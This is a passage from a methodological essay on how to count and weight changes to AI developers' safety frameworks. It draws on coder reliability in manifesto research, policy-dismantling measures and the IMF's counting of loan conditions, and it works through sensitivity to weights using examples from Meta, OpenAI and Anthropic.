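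The official answers are open to dispute too. Benoit asked students to divide a short passage from a manifesto of New Zealand's National Party, which has five natural sentences and, officially, seven quasi-sentences. The official answer splits "a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" at "and". It doesn't split a later sentence in which the party promises to restore the National Development Council and resume consultation with industry, though a government could do one without the other. This may be because employment and the dignity of labor belong to different categories, while the council and the consultation share one. But elsewhere the official answer separates a remark about inflation from one about the external deficit, though both have the same code, so a trainee could reasonably have split the promise about the council as well.

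Agreement on quasi-sentences also looks better than it is because the end of every sentence counts as a boundary. The Euromanifestos Project, which codes manifestos for European elections, trained its coders on the Liberal Democrat excerpt, which has 83 natural sentences and officially 112 quasi-sentences. Dividing it into 112 units takes 111 boundaries, of which 82 are the ends of sentences and 29 are left for the coder to find. Two coders who each placed 29 boundaries inside sentences, but never in the same spot, would still share 82 of 111 boundaries, or 74 percent. Their totals would also match, so U would be zero. A reliability test should therefore report agreement on boundaries inside sentences separately.

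Coders can agree fairly well under a narrower rule. For *Target Based Speech Act Classification in Political Campaign Text* (2019), two annotators independently divided 15 documents from the 2016 Australian election campaign and reached an alpha of 0.84 on exact boundaries. They split a sentence only if its parts performed different kinds of speech act or concerned different parties. For example, they split "We will save Medicare because Medicare is more than just a standard of health" into a promise and a statement of belief.

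A study of safety frameworks could use that rule to separate commitments from the reasons for them. But the rule would keep two promises of the same kind in one sentence as a single unit, and Coder A and Coder B disagree about where to divide such promises. The result therefore doesn't show that coders could reach 0.84 when separating one commitment from the next.

The best-known reliability test of manifesto coding did not test whether coders divide a text into the same units. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, asked trained coders to code sample texts from the Manifesto Project and compared the results with the official codes. They concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem and recommended a much simpler set of categories. According to Benoit's slides, which show results for 17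 coders of a British text and 12 of a New Zealand one, the coders received texts already divided into quasi-sentences. The disagreement was therefore entirely about codes, and coders who also had to divide the text could have disagreed about the units as well.

Benoit and colleagues' comparison of quasi-sentences with natural sentences had a similar limit. They reused one coder's units for each manifesto, so they couldn't show whether another coder would have marked the same quasi-sentences.

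### Dividing text by program

A program that divided text consistently could remove some of this variation. Nikolaev and Papay tested three kinds of language model on dividing manifestos into statements and labeling each one. They trained two on manifestos the project had already coded, always testing on countries left out of the training data. One was a small model that labels each word as the beginning or continuation of a statement, and the other was Flan-T5, which rewrites the text with the labels inserted. They did not train the third, Llama 3.1, but gave it 30 coded examples before each new text.

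This table gives their F1 scores, out of 100, for getting both the boundaries and the label of a statement exactly right:

| Model | Denmark | Netherlands | Bulgaria | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small word-labeling model | 45.4 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 33.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 with 30 examples | 32.7 | 31.3 | 24.9 | 25.1 |

The scores combine two tasks, marking boundaries and labelling statements, so a low score needn't mean that the model misplaced the boundaries. If the small model labels statements about equally well with and without the human coders' boundaries, a rough estimate of its boundary score is 84, which is its overall score without those boundaries (41) as a percentage of its score with them (49). Full stops probably account for many of the correct boundaries.

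It is also unclear how high a good model should score. Mikhaylov and colleagues point out that nearly every manifesto in the project had only one coder. A model gets no credit for dividing a sentence sensibly but differently from that coder, and the spread among trainees suggests that a second person would lose points in the same way. A fair benchmark would compare the model's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people.

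More recent studies with stronger models mostly avoid the problem by scoring sentences. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score manifesto sentences on environmental policy, and its references include a rule-based sentence splitter. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B to score 18,263 sentences from the same 18 British manifestos that Benoit and colleagues had given to online workers. The text had already been divided into those sentences, and several political scientists had rated each one. Both studies examine how well models score a given sentence, not whether a model and a person would divide a text into the same statements or commitments.

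Nikolaev and Papay's setup for Llama would still be useful for coding safety frameworks. At each step, the program allowed the model only to copy the next piece of the original text or to insert a label. The model therefore couldn't paraphrase a promise or skip a passage, and every output corresponded to one possible division of the text. A researcher could apply the same restriction to a newer model and compare the boundaries it marks with a person's, word by word.

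### What Zhu's checks held fixed

Zhu tested the coding of safety frameworks more thoroughly than most content analysts do, but every test used a list of commitments that had already been drawn up. This table shows agreement on whether a change was material and on its outcome, such as weakened or removed.

| Check | Units the coders received | Alpha, materiality | Alpha, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
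| Three re-runs by the original model | All 710 commitments, without codes | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Blind re-coding by the same model | 249 commitments on which a re-run had disagreed with Zhu's codes | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Coding by two other Claude models | 50 sampled commitments | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 |

The figures for the re-runs measure agreement among the runs, and the others measure agreement with Zhu. The value of 0.43 looks worse than it is. The new codes matched Zhu's on materiality for 93 percent of those commitments, but 93 percent of the commitments were material, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

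The high values are good evidence that different runs and models apply the codebook similarly once they have a list of commitments. The re-runs also tested part of the matching between versions, since the model in each run had to decide whether an old commitment, such as Anthropic's assessment triggers, had a counterpart in the new text. But the model couldn't split a listed commitment, merge it with its neighbor or add one that the first round had missed.

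The list may also have made some outcomes easy to code. New commitments make up 173 of the 710 entries. If coders could see that an entry had text only from the later version, they had little left to decide about its outcome. The alpha for outcomes would then partly reflect information in the list.

Zhu also verified 2,130 quoted fields against the framework texts. This check shows that the quoted passages exist, but it can't detect commitments that nobody listed. Zhu's description of the released files doesn't mention the candidate sentences that the model received for the first round, so a reader has to go through the frameworks again to find any omissions.

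Zhu's published totals allow a weak check on the list, because four framework versions each appear in two of the traced pairs, once as the later version and once as the earlier one. For Google DeepMind's version 3.0, the first comparison has 33 old commitments and eight additions, so that version should contain at most 41. The next comparison starts from 39, which fits if two of the old commitments had disappeared. For xAI's December 2025 framework, 43 old commitments and five additions make 48, and the next comparison also starts from 48. But matching totals, like U, don't show that the lists contain the same commitments, and Zhu may have carried one list forward into the next comparison.

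Zhu has released the package of 50 commitments so that a human can code them independently. This would test whether a person agrees with the codes, but not whether they would mark off the same commitments, because Zhu's procedure has already marked off the ones in the package.

### Testing the list

A researcher can start by publishing the list of units, with each unit's exact words and the passages the coders considered but rejected. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's four-sentence passage on pausing training contains three commitments can then find the entry in Zhu's coding sheet and recalculate the results. Publishing the list allows such objections but doesn't show how many there would be.

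To measure that, a second person has to divide a sample of the text without having seen the list. The sample should consist of whole sections from both versions, because someone who receives isolated sentences already knows part of the answer and can't discover omissions. The second coder should have only the written rules and shouldn't discuss the text with the first. The researcher can then report the following, in addition to the totals:

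- alpha for whether the two coders marked the same text as commitments;
- alpha for the boundaries of those commitments;
- agreement on boundaries inside sentences;
- the number of commitments with identical boundaries.

The coders can settle their differences afterwards and produce a joint list for the final tally. But the agreement figures have to come from the lists they made independently.

Language models make it practical to repeat this for a whole corpus, since several models could each draw up a list for every framework version. At least one person should still divide a sample, because models may divide text in similar ways. All the models in Zhu's checks belong to the Claude family, and models from different developers would give a better idea of how much the lists vary.

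Low agreement on units doesn't necessarily undermine a conclusion about direction. A lopsided result like OpenAI's would hold under most changes to the list, but a close one like Meta's might not. The last step is therefore to code both lists and report the loosening share for each. If the two lists point in opposite directions, as they do for Coder A and Coder B, the researcher should publish both shares and identify the passages responsible. Readers can then judge, for example, whether two rounds of testing are one promise or two.

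## Whether every unit should count the same

Two coders can agree on every unit and every code and still disagree about what the total means. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train certain models until its security standard was in place. In the 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft lengthened the interval between discussions of the framework from six months to twelve. Zhu counts one loosening for each, and both codes are right, but few readers would consider the two changes equally important. Changing the unit doesn't solve this, because a promise that takes up more units isn't necessarily more important.

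Some researchers would give important changes a larger weight. They can point out that a plain count also uses weights, all equal to one, and that it is hard to justify counting a change to a pause on training the same as a change to a meeting schedule. Defenders of plain counts reply that a critic can check whether an interval became longer, but nothing in a framework shows that a change to a pause should count ten times as much as a change to an interval. Someone who expects frameworks to erode could therefore choose weights that produce that result.

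### Number and strictness

Political scientists who study policy dismantling, the cutting back of existing policies, have found a partial way around this dispute. *Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun 2011) separates the density of a policy field from its intensity. Density is the number of targets a government regulates, such as pollutants, and the number of instruments it uses on them, such as bans and taxes. Intensity is how strict each instrument is and how many people, companies or activities it covers. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a government that has to adopt a new rule under international law compensates the affected companies by relaxing older ones.

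The same can happen in a safety framework. In this invented revision, the developer doubles the number of risks it tests for, but tests fewer models and tests them less often:

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | 2 | 4 | 2 expansions |
| Tests, one for each risk | 2 | 4 | 2 expansions |
| Strictness of the two old tests | Every three months | Every six months | 2 cuts |
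| Coverage of the two old tests | All models | Largest models only | 2 cuts |

Density rises by four and intensity falls by four. A single net total would be zero, as if the developer had changed nothing.

Zhu's counts provide a real example. In the eight revisions with a published account, developers added 151 commitments and removed or relocated 39, a net gain of 112. They also weakened 148 existing commitments and tightened 54, a net 94 loosenings. If every change counts the same, the two results combine into a small expansion of 18, which hides both the growth in the number of commitments and the weakening of existing ones. Meta's 57 additions account for much of the growth, but even without that revision the number of commitments would have risen by at least 55.

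Separating number from strictness still doesn't distinguish large changes from small ones. Knill and colleagues followed 20 targets of clean air policy in 24 countries from 1976 to 2003 and counted every change as one event, whatever its size. They decided against measuring the size of each change because they saw no common scale for a tax and an emission standard. They also noted that some countries set one standard for all industries while others write a separate one for each.

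A coder could also weight each change by its effect. Knill and colleagues tested whether density and intensity predicted emissions of three air pollutants, and found no consistent relationship. They take this as a reason not to use emissions as a substitute for data on policy. The result should also discourage weighting changes to safety frameworks by the harm they prevent or allow, which is harder to measure than emissions because nobody has a record of the catastrophes that a safeguard averted.

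According to *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025), Bauer and Knill later extended the idea of intensity to include "formal intensity", which covers the staff, money and procedures available to carry out a policy. Anthropic's old estimate of the staff it would need for security falls under formal intensity, so dropping it would count as a cut even if every security control remained. Radaelli and Rangoni also describe cuts that require no decision, as when a government fails to raise social benefits with inflation. A promise to test every six months could likewise become less protective if the developer started releasing models every month. Weighting textual changes can't capture this, because the text hasn't changed.

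### What the IMF learned from counting conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in economic trouble on condition that they carry out reforms. Critics said it imposed too many structural conditions, such as changes to tax administration or the sale of state companies, and in 2000 it set out to use fewer. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) covers 7,139 of these conditions in 216 loan programs. The average stayed at about 17 conditions per program per year.

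The number of conditions in an IMF program depends partly on how the IMF writes a reform. One program might require a government to pass a bankruptcy law. Another might require it to prepare a plan for the law, then draft the law, then pass it. Both programs end with the same law, but a plain count gives one condition for the first and three for the second.

The evaluators therefore also classified conditions by "structural depth", the amount of structural change a condition would bring about if the country met it. They did this for 1,306 conditions in 43 programs. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office summarizes the result as follows:

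| Depth | What the condition requires | Share of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none (score of 0) | Preparing a plan or drafting a law | More than 40% |
| Limited (score of 1) | A one-off step that the government can easily reverse | About half |
| Greatest | New legislation or another durable change | Less than 5% |

A government facing 17 conditions a year would on average have to make less than one durable change. Scoring the plan and the draft as zero also keeps them from inflating the total for the bankruptcy law, but it wouldn't help if the IMF split the law itself in two.

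Measuring depth didn't settle whether there were too many conditions. In response to the evaluation, the IMF (2007) repeated its directors' earlier view that "numbers of conditions are at best a crude metric" and that quality matters more. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office used depth to argue the opposite, since conditions that would change so little could hardly have been critical to a program. Shallow conditions can also be a burden, and the plain count is the right measure for the common criticism that the sheer number of conditions intruded into national policy.

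The evaluators recommended a cap of perhaps four or five conditions a year and wanted the IMF to stop using conditions with little structural content. Both changes are needed because a cap alone would encourage the IMF to pack several reforms into one condition, while banning only the shallow conditions would not limit the number of deep ones.

Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) extracted 55,465 conditions from more than 4,500 IMF loan documents, covering 131 countries. Their paper, *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, reports both the number of conditions and the range of policy areas they cover. Dividing a tax reform into five conditions raises the number but not the range, since all five concern taxation. Both measures rose sharply in 2014, so finer drafting can't fully explain the increase. But the range doesn't measure depth, because an area counts once whether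 the IMF asks for a report or a complete overhaul.

### How much the weights decide

The checklist by Stelling and colleagues is the most developed weighting scheme for safety frameworks. They set the weights according to their own view of what matters for managing risk. Multiplying the shares of the nested groups gives the weight of the criterion on how often a developer tests its models:

25% × 50% × 40% × 25% = 1.25%

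The policy on halting development therefore carries 3.25 percent of the weight, 2.6 times as much as a testing schedule. Some readers will find that ratio too low. They may also be surprised that the three criteria on how precisely a company defines its risk tolerance together carry 7 percent, more than twice the weight of the halting policy.

Stelling and colleagues publish both the weights and the scores, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result. This table shows what happens if governance counts for 10 percent of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three groups for 30 percent each:

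| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total, equal weights | Total, governance at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 21.5 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic when governance gets less than about 19 percent of the weight. G42 can't overtake Anthropic under any weighting, because it scores lower in all four groups. Published scores let a reader tell which comparisons depend on the researcher's priorities.

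Weights can also determine whether a revision counts as an improvement. Suppose a developer's governance score rises by ten points and its risk treatment score falls by eight. With equal weights of 25 percent, its total rises by half a point. With governance at 10 percent and risk treatment at 30 percent, its total falls by 1.4 points.

Scholars of international law have had similar trouble. One influential approach rates international arrangements by how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate to third parties. Radaelli and Rangoni report that scholars using this approach disagreed about how "legalized" the International Court of Justice and the International Atomic Energy Agency are, because they gave the most weight to different dimensions or measured the dimensions differently.

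### One heavy change in Meta's revision

Version 2 of Meta's framework loosened 11 existing commitments and tightened 13, so the plain count suggests that Meta mostly tightened its promises. One of the 11 was its rule on releasing high-risk models. If that change has weight w and the other 23 each have a weight of one,

weighted loosening share = (10 + w) ÷ (23 + w)

| Weight of the release rule | Loosening share |
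|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 46% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 61% |

The plain and weighted totals point in opposite directions if the release rule counts for more than three ordinary changes. That seems a modest weight for the rule that decides whether Meta may release its most dangerous models. But the calculation is one-sided because it gives every tightening a weight of one, and a reader might consider some of those important too.

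A researcher can publish this threshold without choosing a weight. People with different priorities can all accept and use a statement like "The result reverses if the release rule matters more than three times as much as the average change." The result for OpenAI's revision would reverse only if the two tightenings outweighed 30 loosenings, and very few readers would assign weights that extreme.

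### Ways to report unequal changes

Researchers who don't want to rely on a plain total have several alternatives.

Researchers can report counts by category, such as security, governance or outside involvement, so that a reader who cares most about outside testing can look only at the outside involvement count. The IMF evaluation shows why this is useful. The number of conditions barely changed, but a larger share of them fell within the fund's main areas of expertise, such as taxation and public spending. The main weakness is that changes within a category still count equally. The counts also get very small. Zhu found only 20 material changes concerning outside involvement across twelve revisions, an average of fewer than two per revision, so a single disputed code can reverse a majority.

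A researcher can also choose a short list of core commitments before the new version appears. The list might include the conditions for halting development, the rule on releasing dangerous models, outside testing and the publication of results. The researcher then reports whether each one is intact, tighter, looser or gone. Choosing the list in advance prevents the researcher from treating a commitment as core just because the developer weakened it.

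Agreeing on which commitments belong on a core list is the hard part. In 2002 the IMF adopted a rule that conditions had to be "critical" to a program's goals. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the criterion was difficult to apply and left staff a lot of discretion, which partly explains why the number of conditions didn't fall. A core list can also make developers that promised little look better, because they have few core commitments to drop. If developers know the list, they may also keep the wording of a core commitment but loosen a definition it depends on.

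Expert ratings cover every change instead of a selected few. To keep the results from influencing the weights, the researcher could ask several experts to rate the commitments in the old version before they see the new one. But these ratings measure how much a commitment matters, not how much of it a revision removed, so slightly lengthening an interval would get the same weight as deleting the commitment. New commitments would need a separate round of ratings.

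The choice of scale can matter as much as the experts' opinions. Suppose they rate Meta's changes from one to five, giving the release rule a five and every other change a three. The loosenings then add up to 35 and the tightenings to 39, a loosening share of 47 percent, almost the same as in the plain count. Experts who believe that the release rule matters ten times as much as the other changes can't express that on this scale. They could on a scale without an upper limit, but one expert with extreme views could then determine the total.

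Finally, the researcher can publish the full list of changes without a total. This imposes no weights, and a critic can dispute each entry separately. But few people will read it. Anthropic's version 3.0 alone has 86 material changes, and Stelling and colleagues needed more than 100,000 words to explain their scores for twelve frameworks. Most readers would learn about the list from an article whose writer picks out four or five changes and so gives the rest a weight of zero.
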